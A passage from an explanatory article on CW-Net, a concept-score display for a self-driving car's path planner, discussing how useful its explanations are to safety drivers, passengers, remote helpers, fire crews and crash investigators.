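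According to the researchers' project page, as The Rundown reports, drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a commercial display must avoid distracting them. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 27 metres while its driver spends two seconds reading a row of percentages. An experienced safety driver on a track, who expects the car to behave oddly and has been told what each label means, can probably spare those two seconds. A loud warning sound would be more useful than percentages to an owner who has stopped paying attention.

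The project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept with limited scenarios and one type of planner. Nobody has yet shown that it reduces crashes. It already looks useful to engineers and safety drivers, since it corrected beliefs that would have led them to look for problems in the wrong place.

### Explanations when nobody is driving

The safety driver in these tests could slow down or switch to manual control. With a driverless taxi, the people who might receive an explanation have very different abilities to act on it.

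A passenger can do little except call for help or ask to get out. People who question a self-driving car often want to know whether it is working properly, and "approaching stopped vehicle" partly answers that. This message would reassure a passenger during an ordinary wait behind a delivery van, but a passenger whose car is in front of an ambulance would learn more from "I am blocking an emergency vehicle and have called for help". That message describes the car's situation and what happens next, which a ranking of candidate paths does not include.

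A remote helper can make better use of the concept scores, because the car has usually stopped and the helper has more than a few seconds to compare them with live video. If the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle" and the video shows a fire engine with its ladder up, the helper knows that waiting is pointless and can suggest another route. Sorting requests this way might also save time when many arrive together, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. Saving 30 seconds on each of 120 requests would save the staff an hour in total. But a hurried helper may approve a plan because its label sounds right, so the trial with scores from a different drive would be worth running on remote staff before a company relied on the display.

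These explanations are least useful to the fire crew. A captain in the road cannot learn from a concept score on a screen inside the cabin whether the car will stay put or how to move it, and a firefighter does not need to know which path ranked second. A sign on the outside that reads "stopped, will not move" would be more useful if it were connected to the brakes and not only to the planner, because in the cyclist test the planner's output was to keep going while the car stood still.

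An investigator can use the most detail and has weeks to study it. Waymo's recall report on work zones did not establish whether its cars had failed to recognise the closure or had given priority to other hazards. A record of the concept scores could help tell which. A low score for "work zone" on every candidate path would suggest a recognition problem, while a high score on the paths that entered the closure would suggest a problem with the weight the planner gave that score. The investigator could then change one score, run the planner again and check whether the new path avoids the closure.

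To find the cause, an investigator needs a record of the scores of the paths the car rejected, because the cause lies in the differences between paths. The record must also include every moment when the fallback layer took over. With only the concept display from the cyclist test, an investigator would know that the planner favored continuing and that the car stopped, but not why the car didn't follow the planner.
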